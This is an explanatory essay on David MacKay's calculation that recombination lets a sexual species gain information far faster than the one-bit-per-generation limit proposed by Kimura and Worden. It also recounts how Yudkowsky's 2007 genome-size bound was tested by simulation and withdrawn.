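# MacKay's result on sex and the speed of evolution

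## Bits of selection and the one-bit speed limit

Several evolutionary theorists have argued that natural selection can add at most about one bit of information per generation to a species. The physicist David MacKay calculated in 1999, and again in a 2003 textbook, that a sexually reproducing species with a large genome can gain thousands of bits per generation.

An organism's genome is its full set of hereditary instructions, a long sequence built from four chemical units called bases. The human genome has about three billion bases. It takes two bits to pick one base out of four, so the sequence could hold at most six billion bits. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik think the real content is far smaller, because much of the sequence is to some degree random (*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, 2022).

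Genome sequences vary among members of a species, and the alternative versions of a gene, or of a single site in the genome, are called alleles. New alleles arise by mutation, an error in copying. In sexual species, recombination mixes the genomes of two parents, so that at each site a child has the allele of one parent or the other. In asexual species, a child inherits its only parent's whole genome, good and bad alleles together, plus any new mutations. Selection makes some alleles more common because their carriers survive and breed more often than others. An allele has reached fixation when every member of the population carries it.

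### Counting selection in bits

A bit is the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. Finding one house among sixteen takes four bits, and three bits narrow the sixteen down to two. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, equated receiving information with a drop in uncertainty. *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) applies the same view to evolution.

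Early death and failure to breed also narrow down a set. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, used the example of two parents with sixteen children. For the population to stay the same size, only two of the sixteen can breed, on average, which gives log₂(16/2) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits of selection. If a pair has four children and two of them breed, there is 1 bit of selection, which Yudkowsky took as roughly right for mammals. Many mammals have more than four young, but selection is far from perfect at removing the least fit.

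Counting survivors measures how strongly selection acts on a population. The effect of selection can be measured by the information gained when it fixes an allele, meaning that every genome comes to carry it. If a fraction p of the population carries the allele at first, fixation raises the probability that a randomly drawn genome has it from p to 1, a gain of log₂(1/p) bits. Fixing an allele that starts in half the population yields one bit, and fixing one that starts in a single genome out of 1,024 yields ten. Because the measure is logarithmic, independent gains add up. Two unrelated alleles, each present in half the genomes, occur together by chance in a quarter of them, so fixing both yields two bits.

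If half of each generation survives to breed, a rare allele's frequency can at most double in a generation, which happens when all its carriers survive. Each doubling is a gain of one bit, so an allele that starts at 1 in 1,024 needs at least ten generations to reach fixation. If only one in eight survives, the frequency can rise at most eightfold, a gain of three bits. These limits hold for any single allele, but they don't settle what happens when selection acts on thousands of alleles at once while sex keeps reshuffling them, and theorists disagree about that case.

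### Kimura and the cost of replacing an allele

Biologists had the idea of a speed limit on evolution before anyone stated it in bits. In 1957 J. B. S. Haldane worked out how much extra reproduction and death it takes for a species to replace one allele with a better one. A review essay in *Inference* gives a simple example, in which a new mutant leaves ten offspring and each of them leaves ten more. The 100 carriers in the second generation take the places of about 100 non-carriers who would otherwise have been born. Replacement therefore requires carriers of the new allele to reproduce more and carriers of the old one to die more. A species can produce only so many young, so it can replace its alleles only so fast. Haldane thought this requirement was perhaps the main thing that determines the speed of evolution.

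The population geneticist Motoo Kimura converted the cost into bits in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He defined the amount of genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would occur by chance, which for an allele at frequency p is the log₂(1/p) above. He showed that information accumulates at a rate proportional to the substitutional load, his term for the fitness a population forgoes while a better allele replaces a worse one.

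The proportionality is easy to derive for organisms with one copy of each gene. Fitness here is the rate of growth, and carriers of the new allele grow faster than the rest by s. When a fraction x of the population carries the allele, the average growth rate is s(1 − x) below that of the carriers, and this shortfall is the load at that moment. The fraction x rises at the rate s·x(1 − x). Dividing the load by this rate gives 1/x, the load per unit of frequency gained, and integrating 1/x from the starting frequency p to 1 gives a total load of ln(1/p).

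The advantage s has dropped out. A slightly better allele spreads slowly and costs little in each generation, a much better one spreads fast and costs a lot, and the total comes to the same. Since log₂(1/p) is just ln(1/p) divided by ln 2, the load per generation, Lₑ, fixes the rate of gain:

information gained per generation = Lₑ / ln 2

If a population can at most double in a generation, its load can be at most ln 2, for which the formula gives exactly one bit. MacKay read Kimura this way, attributing to him a maximum of one bit per generation, where a generation is the time the population takes to double.

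Kimura's own estimate of the actual rate was lower. He put Lₑ at 0.199, or about 0.29 bits per generation, and concluded that the ancestors of today's higher animals had accumulated about 10⁸ bits since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago, which implies about one generation a year. He argued that these bits must correspond to the improved organization of higher animals over their Cambrian ancestors. They amount to about 12 megabytes, under 2 per cent of what three billion bases could hold. Kimura derived the 0.199 from his hypothesis that evolution adjusts mutation rates and the dominance of alleles to minimize a population's total load. He did not measure it, so the estimate of 10⁸ bits is only as reliable as that hypothesis.

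### Worden's bound

Kimura counted information in the genome. In a 1995 paper in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*, Robert Worden counted it in the phenotype, the observable body and behaviour that the genome helps to produce. He claimed that a limit of the same size holds whether or not the species reproduces sexually. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), a postscript to that paper, restates the argument and defends it against MacKay.

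MacKay turned to the phenotype because the raw capacity of a genome, at two bits per base, bears no simple relation to how much useful design an organism contains. He needed a quantity that selection changes and that a biologist could in principle observe, and he called it "genetic information in the phenotype", or GIP. In his example, half the individuals in species A have blue eyes and half have brown, at random, while all of species B have blue. Species B has one more bit of GIP because its eye colour is fixed at one of two equally likely options. The definition also covers traits that vary continuously. If two species both have a mean weight of 50 kilograms, but the standard deviation is 10 kilograms in the first and 5 in the second, the second has one more bit, since halving the spread halves the range of likely values.

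For a trait with K possible values, in proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, GIP is log₂ K plus the sum of the terms pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is zero when all the values are equally common and log₂ K when everyone has the same one. With two eye colours in equal numbers, GIP is 1 − 1 = 0, and with blue eyes alone it is 1 + 0 = 1. GIP is defined only for a species, not for a single animal. Nobody can list every trait an organism has, so only differences in GIP, between two species or between two generations of one species, have a definite value.

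Worden's measure and Kimura's agree on the eye-colour example, where the favoured allele starts in half the population, but they can differ. A species that goes from nearly all brown eyes to all blue gains many bits by Kimura's count but almost none by Worden's GIP formula, because its eye colour was nearly uniform before the change and is uniform after it.

If each mating pair has N offspring on average, then over the long run GIP cannot grow faster than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation. The limit is three bits for sixteen offspring and one bit for four. With two offspring it is zero, because both must survive to replace their parents, leaving none for selection to remove.

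Real rates should fall well below the ceiling. Worden considers a case in which blue-eyed individuals in species A survive 20 per cent better than brown-eyed ones. If we assume for simplicity that eye colour passes unchanged from parent to child, the ratio of blue to brown grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation, and it takes about 25 generations to get from an even split to 99 per cent blue. Over that time the species gains 0.92 bits, or less than a twenty-fifth of a bit per generation, even though a 20 per cent advantage is large for a natural population.

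Worden regards the bound as easy to prove for asexual reproduction without mutation, where the argument is essentially the doubling calculation above applied to whole genomes. Harmful mutations and the wait for useful ones only slow the gain. Most of the 1995 paper extends the result to sexual reproduction with recombination, and to populations that are finite or unevenly mixed. John Maynard Smith, a leading evolutionary theorist of the time, refereed the paper. Worden concedes that the mathematics of this extension was "not rigorous" and that some complication he had overlooked might upset the result, though he expected any such effect to be small. This matters because the case he did not prove rigorously, a population with recombination, is the one in which MacKay found the much faster rate. Hledík and colleagues, who prove a more general bound, add that Kimura's and Worden's limits were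 so strict partly because their calculations left out chance.

Worden also restricts the bound to long-run averages. Suppose a single genetic switch had turned off eye development in moles, which have little use for eyes, but left the instructions for building an eye intact in the genome. If a descendant species returned to the light, reversing the switch could restore this complex organ within a few generations, far faster than the bound allows. But selection would have accumulated those instructions long before, at the usual pace.

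### A total for the whole gene pool

The limit applies to the whole species, not to each animal or family. Selection can contribute at most log₂(N/2) bits of information per generation, summed over every trait. This limit is the same for a thousand breeding pairs as for a million. According to the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, a species with litters of sixteen gets three bits in total, not three per couple.

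All the traits under selection share the limit of about one bit per generation. Yudkowsky imagines one mutation that gives its carriers 50 per cent more offspring and another that gives 1 per cent more. An animal with only the first will very often outbreed an animal with only the second, so the large advantage interferes with the spread of the small one. Worden similarly reasons that if the species as a whole gains about a bit per generation, and some of that goes to the immune system and the rest of the body, the brain will get less than a bit.

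A limit on information also limits how intricate an adaptation can be. Chris Watkins, a computer scientist, explains the connection with a thought experiment in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*. A geneticist in prison wants to send a message to a colleague outside, and she can do so only by breeding fruit flies in her cell, choosing which ones reproduce over many generations. She releases the last generation, and the colleague catches one fly and reads its genome. He may catch only one because every fly must carry the instructions for building a fly. She can send as many different messages as there are distinct varieties she can reliably breed. In the wild, the environment determines which organisms reproduce, and the fewer bits this selection can put into a genome, the less precisely it can specify a body or an instinct.

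Worden drew similar conclusions about the brain. Animals with brains have gone through perhaps 100 million generations in the last half billion years. If the nervous system received a tenth of a bit in each generation, its design contains at most about 10 million bits, a little over a megabyte. The human brain's rapid enlargement happened only in the last two million years or so, so Worden infers that at most a few per cent of the brain's design is peculiar to humans.

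Because of figures like these, the limit interests people who compare evolution with engineering, as Yudkowsky did in 2007 and Potter did more recently in *Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition* (2026). An engineer can type thousands of bits of design in an hour. Peck and Waxman estimate that 49 megabytes would hold the text of about 80 English books of average length, so one book is roughly five million bits. At one bit per generation, a species would need five million generations to gain as much information as one book contains, or 100 million years if a generation lasts 20 years. Worden puts the rate implied by MacKay's result at up to 10,000 bits per generation for a genome of human size. At that rate, the same gain would take 500 generations, or 10,000 years.

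## MacKay's model and the square-root result

MacKay's calculation first appeared in a 1999 preprint, *Rate of information acquisition by a species subject to natural selection*, and became chapter 19 of his textbook *Information Theory, Inference and Learning Algorithms* (2003). MacKay (2002), a draft of that book, gives the full algebra and adds several simulations.

One bit per generation seemed to MacKay too slow to account for the difference between apes and humans. He counted 400,000 generations since the two lineages split (4 million years, at 10 years each), which would have supplied only 400,000 bits. Humans share about 98.4 per cent of their DNA with chimpanzees, and he estimated that describing the remaining differences takes about 700 million bits. MacKay allowed that many of these differences might be redundant or have no effect on fitness, but he wondered whether that could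 explain a gap of more than a thousandfold. The comparison is only a hint that the rate is too slow, because his estimate does not separate the changes that selection favoured from those that spread by chance.

### The model

A genome in the model is a row of G sites, each either good (1) or bad (0). An individual's fitness F is its number of good sites, and its normalized fitness f is F divided by G. A random genome has an f of about 1/2, and a perfect one has f = 1. Fitness is additive, meaning that a good site adds the same amount to fitness whatever the other sites hold. MacKay called the model crude and said he chose it because it readily gives simple results.

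The population has N individuals, each with a single copy of its genome. In every generation they produce 2N children and die, and the N fittest children become the next parents. Biologists call this truncation selection. In the asexual version, each parent has two children, and copying flips each site between good and bad with probability m, the mutation rate. In the sexual version, the parents form N/2 random couples with four children each, and a child inherits each site from either parent with equal probability. Half the children survive in both versions, so Worden's limit would be one bit per generation in each.

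To count the information gained, MacKay adapted Kimura's measure. If a fraction f of the population has the good version of a site, that site contributes log₂(f / ½) bits. When the fraction is the same at every site, the total is

I = G log₂(2f)

A random population has zero bits of information, and a perfect one has G bits. Taking one site from half good to all good adds one bit but only 1/2 to the average F, because half the population already had the good version. Across all G sites, the climb from f = 1/2 to f = 1 adds G bits and G/2 to the average F. As a rule of thumb, MacKay took information to grow twice as fast as F, though the exact ratio falls from about 2.9 bits per unit of F at the start of the climb to about 1.4 at the end.

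MacKay also considered a different definition of the information a species gains. After one generation of selection, someone who could read every genome in a large population could work out nearly all of the ideal genome by taking a majority vote at each site. By that standard, the species gains almost G bits in a single generation. But only an outside observer has this information, and no animal in the population is yet much fitter than its parents.

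### Without sex

Mutation is the only source of new variation in the asexual population, and once more than half the sites are good, a random flip is more likely to lower fitness than to raise it. On average, mutation breaks mfG good sites in each genome and repairs m(1 − f)G bad ones, so the children's mean fitness is 2mG(f − ½) lower than their parents'.

Mutation also makes the children differ from one another, which gives selection something to act on. Each flip moves F up or down by one, and a genome suffers about mG flips, so mutation adds about mG to the variance of F (the square of its standard deviation). Selection takes variance away. In a bell-shaped distribution, the top half has a mean 0.8 standard deviations above the overall mean, and only 36 per cent of the original variance. The variance settles at the level where the 64 per cent lost to selection equals the mG that mutation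 adds. The exact fraction lost is 2/π, so the variance before selection is (π/2)mG. The exact value of the 0.8 is √(2/π), and multiplying it by the standard deviation, √(πmG/2), gives a gain from selection of √(mG). The net change in F per generation is then

√(mG) − 2mG(f − ½)

A higher mutation rate increases both terms, but the benefit grows only as the square root of m, while the cost grows in proportion to m. The best rate is m = 1/(16G(f − ½)²), at which the gain in F per generation is

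1 / (8(f − ½))

This formula does not depend on genome size. At first, F rises by more than one site per generation, because about half the sites are wrong and a flip is nearly as likely to help as to hurt. After G/16 generations, f reaches 5/8, and from then on F rises by less than one site per generation. When nearly all sites are correct, the best mutation rate is one mutation per four genomes, and F rises by a quarter of a site per generation.

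Dividing the gain by G gives the rate of change of f, and integrating from f = 1/2 gives (f − ½)² = t/(4G), where t is the number of generations. So f reaches 1 after G generations, when the population has gained G bits. This average of one bit per generation agrees with Kimura's limit. Even this pace requires adjusting the mutation rate to its best value at every stage. With a constant rate of a quarter of a mutation per genome, the climb takes about 1.4G generations according to MacKay's equations.

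### With sex

Recombination produces variety without lowering average fitness. If two parents each have fG good sites, scattered independently, about f²G sites are good in both, and the child is certain to inherit those. Another 2f(1 − f)G are good in only one parent, and the child gets the good version of each with probability 1/2. The child's expected fitness is f²G + f(1 − f)G = fG, the same as its parents'. The sites where the parents differ act as fair coin flips, each adding 1/4 to the variance, so the variance among the couple's children is ½f(1 − f)G.

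For a genome of 10,000 sites at f = 3/4, the best mutation rate without sex is one flip per genome, which gives the fitness of a parent's children a standard deviation of about one site. Recombination gives the fitness of a couple's children a standard deviation of about 31 sites, without lowering their mean fitness.

The parents' own differences add to the spread. A child's expected fitness is the average of its two parents', so half the variance among the parents carries over to the children. If V is the variance among all the children before selection, the survivors have 0.36V, and half of that passes to the next generation. At equilibrium, V = 0.18V + ½f(1 − f)G, which makes V about 0.61f(1 − f)G. Selection again raises the mean by 0.8 standard deviations, and the gain in F per generation is

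η√(G f(1 − f)), where η = √(2/(π + 2)) ≈ 0.62

This derivation uses the approximations that mating mixes the genes quickly enough to keep the sites statistically independent and that the fraction of good alleles, f, is the same at every site. If both hold throughout, f rises as ½[1 + sin(ηt/√G)] and reaches 1 after (π/2η)√G generations, or about 2.5√G.

| Sites in the genome (G) | Generations to perfection without sex | Generations to perfection with sex | Average gain with sex (bits per generation) |
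|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 250 | 40 |
| 100 million | 100 million | 25,000 | 4,000 |

The average gain with sex is about 0.4√G bits per generation. The 10,000 bits Worden mentions for a human-sized genome is √G, without the factor of 0.4.

No single allele spreads faster than the doubling limit allows. With 100 million sites at f = 1/2, one round of selection adds about 3,100 good sites to the average genome, but this raises the frequency of each good allele only from 50 per cent to 50.003 per cent. The total is large because so many sites improve at once. In an asexual population, two good mutations that arise in different families can never combine in one descendant, so one family spreads at the expense of the other. Recombination lets a child inherit both mutations.

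The square-root result also holds without truncation selection. MacKay found that if random pairs compete and the fitter of each pair breeds, progress is slower only by a factor of √2. After finishing the work, he learned that researchers studying genetic algorithms (computer programs that solve problems by breeding candidate solutions) had already found the same √G growth in similar models.

### How much mutation a population can tolerate

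Selection also has to repair damage, and the same equations show how much copying error it can keep up with. Without sex, the gain √(mG) exceeds the loss 2mG(f − ½) only if

m < 1 / (G(2f − 1)²)

For a nearly perfect population, this limit is about 1/G, or one error per genome per generation. A species could exceed it by having more young, but the chance that a child has no new mutations is only about e^(−mG), so a mother would need roughly e^(mG) offspring to have a good chance of one as fit as she is. At ten errors per genome, that is about 22,000 offspring.

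With sex, the loss is at most mG, and recombination alone supplies a gain of η√(G f(1 − f)), so fitness still rises if

m < η√(f(1 − f)/G)

This limit is of order 1/√G. With 100 million sites at f = 0.9, a sexual population can tolerate about 1,900 errors per genome per generation, and an asexual one about 1.6. MacKay noted in the draft that the constants in this part needed checking, but they follow from the balance of variances above. The advantage of sex disappears at f = 1, because recombining identical perfect genomes produces no variety. A sexual population under heavy mutation therefore settles somewhat below f = 1.

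Where it settles is easiest to work out if mutations only ever break good sites. This is closer to the case in which each site stands for a whole gene, since a random change is far likelier to ruin a working gene than to mend a broken one. Each generation then loses mfG good sites. Setting this equal to the gain η√(G f(1 − f)) and rearranging gives

f/(1 − f) ≈ η²/(m²G)

With 100 million sites and m = 10⁻⁵, mutation would break 1,000 sites per generation in a perfect genome. A sexual population keeps 97.5 per cent of its sites good, a ratio of good to broken sites of about 39. Without sex, the loss mfG balances the gain √(mfG) only when mfG = 1, so the fraction of good sites, f, would fall to about one in a thousand.

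These results also give a complexity bound, a limit on how much functional genome selection can maintain against mutation. For a mutation rate m, the largest genome is of order 1/m without sex and 1/m² with it. At m = 10⁻⁸, the rate MacKay used for humans and apes, the limits are about 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ sites. Hledík and colleagues report that early theory put the limit at about 1/m, and that later work found it could be exceeded, notably through recombination.

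MacKay used the asexual limit to predict that, allowing for broods of up to 20,000, every species with more than a billion coding bases (those that specify proteins) recombines at least occasionally. An obvious species to test this on was the bdelloid rotifer, a tiny freshwater animal that appears to have stopped reproducing sexually altogether. He did not know the size of its genome, but if it was similar to that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 60 million coding bases, the rotifer would be well under the limit.

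### MacKay's simulations

MacKay tested the approximations on simulated populations of 1,000 individuals with 1,000 sites each, starting from random genomes. With sex and no mutation, average fitness followed the sine curve closely. The asexual theory is rougher, because F changes in whole steps and its distribution is lopsided, but he judged that its predictions broadly matched the simulations. At six mutations per genome, the equations predict that the asexual population stops improving with about 70 per cent of its sites good, and the sexual one with about 94 per cent.

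The theory fitted poorly only when N was smaller than about √G. In a small population, some bad alleles reach fixation by accident, often because they shared a genome with good ones, and recombination cannot restore a version that nobody carries any more. MacKay cites Baum and colleagues, who analysed a similar model and found that it takes a population of about √G(log G)² to make such accidents unlikely. Information theory also sets a limit, because a record of which of the 2N children survived contains at most 2N bits. A population much smaller than √G therefore cannot gain √G bits per generation.

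The basic model shuffles every site independently, but neighbouring sites on a real chromosome tend to be inherited together. MacKay tried two more realistic schemes, each with about 50 crossovers (switches from one parent's sequence to the other's) per 1,000 sites. Crossovers could happen anywhere in one scheme, but only at hotspots ten sites apart in the other. Large populations gained fitness about as fast as before. But bad alleles became fixed in larger populations than they did under independent shuffling, and the hotspots made this worse.

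MacKay also ran a version in which fitness depended on pairs of sites rather than being a sum over single sites. The genome had 1,000 pairs, and a pair counted towards fitness only if exactly one of its two sites was a 1. Recombination can do harm in this version. If one parent has 1 and 0 at a pair and the other has 0 and 1, the pair counts for both parents, but half their children get two 1s or two 0s, which do not count. With 100 individuals and two mutations per genome, the sexual population did worse than the asexual one at first, but later overtook it because it was better at clearing out mutations. The early disadvantage does not fit Worden's statement that the fast gain survived unchanged in all of MacKay's variants. Populations with the additive fitness function also improved faster than those with the paired one. MacKay inferred that evolution would favour genomes organized so that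 their sites interact only weakly.

### Why sex exists

Sex is a puzzle for evolutionary theory because a mother who mates passes on only half her genes, while one who reproduces alone passes on all of them. MacKay argued that the √G advantage outweighs this disadvantage in species with large genomes, both while they are adapting and afterwards, when selection only has to counteract mutation. On this account, simple organisms can manage without sex because their genomes are small. He credited Alexey Kondrashov with pointing out in 1988 how large the advantage is.

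To test the argument, MacKay let one of the 1,000 sites determine whether an individual reproduced sexually or alone, and gave a lone mother as many children as a couple. Half the population started with each version of that site. While fitness was still climbing, groups of asexual individuals appeared now and then, but their sexual relatives overtook them within a few generations. After fitness stopped climbing, the outcome depended on the mutation rate. Asexual mothers with four children each can tolerate about two mutations per genome. They took over when the rate was one mutation per genome, but never when it was four. Once they had taken over, sex tended not to return, because a small group of sexual individuals soon becomes inbred and loses the benefit of recombination.

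## Yudkowsky's 2007 argument and the comparison with designers

On 3 November 2007 Yudkowsky quoted a remark he had heard the biologist Cynthia Kenyon make at a dinner, that one graduate student can do in an hour what evolution could not do in a billion years. The next day, in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, he argued that copying errors limit how much working design a species can hold, so beyond some point extra time adds nothing. He was answering the objection that evolution has had 3.85 billion years, so its cumulative power might still exceed human intelligence.

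One reader objected that natural selection produced humans, so their inventions count as its products too. Yudkowsky compared this to crediting Einstein's mother with his physics.

### How Yudkowsky reached 25 megabytes

Yudkowsky started from the limit of about one bit of selection per generation for a whole mammalian gene pool and combined it with a rule known as "one mutation, one death". A mutation that gives each carrier a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from it will spread, on average, to about 10,000 individuals before it kills one. A mutation that kills every embryo carrying it never spreads. Either kind of mutation leads to one death, so it takes as much selection to keep a trivial site intact as a vital one.

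Mammals miscopy about one base in 10⁸ per generation. A genome with 10⁸ useful bases would therefore pick up about one harmful mutation per child, and one with three billion would pick up about 30. If removing each harmful mutation takes one death, and only about half the children can die, selection can remove roughly one mutation per child. It can therefore maintain at most about 10⁸ useful bases, or 25 megabytes at two bits each. The human genome is about 30 times that size, so Yudkowsky concluded that nearly all the DNA that looks like junk really is junk.

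Yudkowsky took the idea of a ceiling from the biologist George Williams, who had argued for it in 1966, but the figure of 25 megabytes was his own. He also inferred that animals had reached the ceiling within 100 million generations of the first multicellular life, and that later adaptations had only replaced earlier ones.

The ceiling applies to every base where a change would lower fitness, regardless of how the base arose. Yudkowsky conceded in the comments that evolution can copy a whole gene and then modify the copy, which adds many useful bases faster than adding them one bit at a time. But selection must then protect all the new bases from copying errors, so he thought the ceiling still held.

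### The simulations

A commenter called Cyan brought up MacKay's preprint. Yudkowsky did not see how eliminating half the organisms could add more than one bit to the allele frequencies, and he replied that MacKay was counting a different kind of bit. Cyan then pointed out that MacKay's equations contradicted the ceiling as well as the speed limit, because they let a sexual species maintain about 1/m² sites instead of 1/m. Cyan wrote that either MacKay had made an error or one bit per halving was "just the wrong abstraction for the job".

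Another commenter, Wei Dai, gave an example in which two parents, each with 100 good genes and 100 bad ones, have four children. Two inherit 110 good genes and 90 bad, and the other two inherit 90 good and 110 bad. If only the first two breed, a single generation removes ten bad genes from the average genome instead of one. MacKay's formula gives a gain of only about four for a genome of this size, which is still well above one.

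Yudkowsky found MacKay's logic "disturbingly persuasive" and wrote a short program to test it. Each couple had four children, each child got a random mixture of its parents' genes, and the fitter half of the population bred. At a mutation rate of 0.1 per site, he expected selection to maintain 10 good sites, but it maintained 20. The number of sites maintained grew with the logarithm of the number of children, as Worden's limit does. Yudkowsky had thought MacKay's result implied that it would grow with the square root of genome size, but it did not.

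MacKay's equations explain most of this. The √G in his result is a rate of improvement, whereas the number of good sites that a long genome can hold under heavy mutation settles near 0.39/m² whatever the genome's length, or 39 sites at m = 0.1. Small populations keep fewer, because they lose some good alleles by chance. Repeating MacKay's derivation for larger families gives about 0.92/m² for eight children per couple and 1.49/m² for sixteen, so each doubling of family size adds a similar amount. MacKay's model therefore also predicts the logarithmic growth that Yudkowsky saw, so that growth does not favour Worden.

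Dai rewrote the program to run faster and ran it with 1,000 individuals with 1,000 sites each, at mutation rates m from 0.03 to 0.14. The number of good sites rose in proportion to 1/m², not 1/m, as long as 1/m² was small compared with the genome. Extending the runs from 300 generations to 5,000 made little difference. A population of 100 kept about a third fewer good sites, but the number was still proportional to 1/m². At m = 0.005, the population kept about 947 good sites, compared with a limit of 200 under Yudkowsky's argument and about 940 at MacKay's predicted equilibrium.

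Yudkowsky wrote that the results made no sense to him and asked whether any professional evolutionary theorists were reading. Dai answered that MacKay had already predicted the results. MacKay's equation needed only a small change, because mutations in the program could break good sites but never repair bad ones.

A later commenter modified Yudkowsky's program to compare different kinds of reproduction. The last column of the table shows the results when individuals mate with others of similar fitness.

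| Mutation rate (m) | Yudkowsky's limit (1/m) | Good sites kept without sex | Good sites kept with random mating | Good sites kept when like mates with like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 25–26 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 12–13 | not given | 66 |
| 0.025 | 40 | 27 | not given | not given |

Without sex, halving the mutation rate doubles the number of good sites, as Yudkowsky's argument implies. His limit is slightly too high for an asexual population. If such a population can at most double in a generation, its fittest members replace themselves only when at least half their offspring have no new harmful mutations. That limits them to about 0.69/m good sites, or 7, 14 and 28 at the three mutation rates, which is close to the program's results.

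### One death, many mutations

Yudkowsky was right that every harmful mutation has to leave the population through some carrier's failure to breed, but he mistakenly assumed that each such failure removes only one. Suppose genomes carry an average of 100 harmful mutations, scattered independently. The standard deviation is then about 10, so the worse half of the population averages 108 and the better half 92. If only the better half breeds, the average falls by eight in one generation. In MacKay's model, selection steadily removes about six mutations per genome each generation, because earlier selection has already narrowed the spread, so the population can absorb about six new ones per genome each time without getting worse.

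Sex keeps recreating the spread in how many bad alleles children inherit, and those who inherit more than their share remove many bad alleles from the population when they fail to breed.

Sex also makes selection more effective as harmful mutations build up. In a sexual population, four times as many harmful mutations mean twice the standard deviation, so selection removes twice as many mutations per generation. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who commented at length on the 2007 post, had concluded that a genome must be either almost intact or largely scrambled. He imagined a string of bits in which selection corrects one wrong bit at each step and then two random bits flip. The string settles with only three quarters of its bits correct, and if many more bits flip than selection can correct, it becomes mostly random. But unlike selection in a sexual population, selection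 in his example corrects the same number of bits however many are wrong.

Yudkowsky added a warning to the post and asked readers not to cite his calculation. He withdrew only the mathematics he had worked out himself. He still thought that roughly one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution, that dogs are no more complex than dinosaurs were, and that a fully meaningful genome should have more than 25,000 genes.

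None of these points establishes a ceiling. Dai replied that species might gain information slowly because helpful mutations are rare, and that there could be many other reasons why dogs are no more complex than dinosaurs. The gene count covers only the instructions for making proteins. As another commenter noted, the body uses collagen in skin, tendons and muscle, and the genome also has to specify when and where to make it. The failure of the calculation removes one argument that most human DNA can't be useful, but it doesn't show that most of it is useful.

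### How much of the human genome selection protects

Aaronson noticed that the bound could be tested, because it implied that no organism should have more than 25 megabytes of functional DNA. Peck and Waxman give a minimum of 49 megabytes for humans, based on evidence that selection acts against small changes in at least 7 per cent of the genome. That is about 200 million bases, twice Yudkowsky's ceiling.

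A factor of two does not decisively refute a bound calculated from round numbers. One commenter on the 2007 post thought the limit might be nearer 40 megabytes, because some mutations within genes leave the protein unchanged. The simulations are stronger evidence against the bound, since they show that the reasoning behind it fails for sexual species.

Peck and Waxman themselves warn that counting protected sites is an unreliable way to measure the information selection has created. Their example is the NK model, a standard model of epistasis, in which one site's effect on fitness can depend on what is present at others. In the extreme case, where every site interacts with every other, a random genome of five million sites improves through only about 17 mutations before any further single change would make it worse. Selection then protects every site, so the count gives ten million bits.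 But selection has altered only about one site in 300,000, and the rest of the sequence is still random.

This warning doesn't make the 25-megabyte bound correct, because Yudkowsky was counting the bases that selection has to protect from copying errors, and a base that arrived by chance needs as much protection as one that selection put there.

### What the limit was supposed to show about designers

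While the bound still seemed sound, Aaronson considered what it would mean for engineers. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a computer can be any size even if its parts sometimes fail, provided the failure rate stays below a threshold and the machine uses error-correcting codes. These codes store information redundantly so that the machine can detect and undo damage. Evolution had apparently never produced such codes for whole genomes. Aaronson thought this might mean either that it should be easier than people expect for computers to surpass billions of years of evolution, or that 25 megabytes is enough for pretty much anything.

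Both morals depend on the ceiling. If a sexual species can maintain on the order of 1/m² sites, the limit at mammalian mutation rates is more than a million times the size of the human genome. Human DNA could then be short for some other reason, and its length would be little evidence of how much design evolution can produce or how much a mind requires.

Yudkowsky was more careful when he returned to the idea in November 2008, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly artificial intelligence might advance. He admitted mistakes in describing the theory. He used sex as an example of an innovation that changed how evolution works, and expected it both to speed up adaptation and to increase the amount of information a species can maintain. MacKay's equations imply both effects. But Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could easily see such effects in the fossil record.

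Phil Goetz, another writer on LessWrong, argued in *Information theory and FOOM* that evolution uses information better than human science does. ("FOOM" is slang for an AI improving itself explosively.) He measured genetic information by counting protein domains, the modules from which cells build proteins. About 64 per cent of known domains had evolved before complex cells split from bacteria some two billion years ago. By this measure, evolution has added information ever more slowly while intelligence has increased ever faster, so each new bit seems to yield more intelligence than the last. Science, by contrast, has diminishing returns, since a discovery now takes more money and more researchers than it did in 1900. Goetz therefore thought that an AI that used information as efficiently as evolution could learn vastly more from what humans already know.

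Goetz called some of his own assumptions irresponsible and marked the analogy between evolving intelligence and discovering knowledge as the weak point. A reader objected that counting domains misses much of what matters for survival, such as when the cell makes each protein. Another linked to a summary of the speed-limit argument as support. Goetz rejected the one-bit limit, pointing out that organisms with more mutations are more likely to die, so a death removes more than one mutation on average. The summary's author, evidently Yudkowsky, replied that mathematical assumptions are easier to come by than empirical truths, and that the real problem was to find out whether nature is closer to Worden's assumptions or to MacKay's.

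A more recent essay, *Selection As Noisy Channel*, revives the idea of a limit in a form that suits asexual populations. Its author wrote it in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, with Richard Ngo as mentor. Selection transmits information from the environment to the population, and chance in who reproduces acts as noise. The capacity of this channel is approximately

½ ln(1 + Nₑ × variance of ln w) nats per generation

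where a nat is about 1.44 bits, w is fitness, and Nₑ is the effective population size, which measures how strongly chance affects allele frequencies. With an effective population of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 10 per cent in fitness, the capacity is about 3.3 bits. A population 100 times larger would have only about 3.3 bits more.

The author expressly excludes anything that reproduces sexually, because recombination breaks up the units that the basic equation tracks. Yet the author then uses the limit to explain why most genetic variation has no effect on fitness, citing evidence from mammals and arguing that selection can act on only a small fraction of sites at once. This doesn't follow for a sexual species, since selection in MacKay's model improves thousands of sites in the same generation. The explanation may still be right for other reasons, but the channel capacity does not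 establish it. The author ultimately hopes to explain neural networks by competition between the circuits that form inside them during training, so it would matter whether circuits can recombine in anything like the way genes do.

### Weaknesses that need no speed limit

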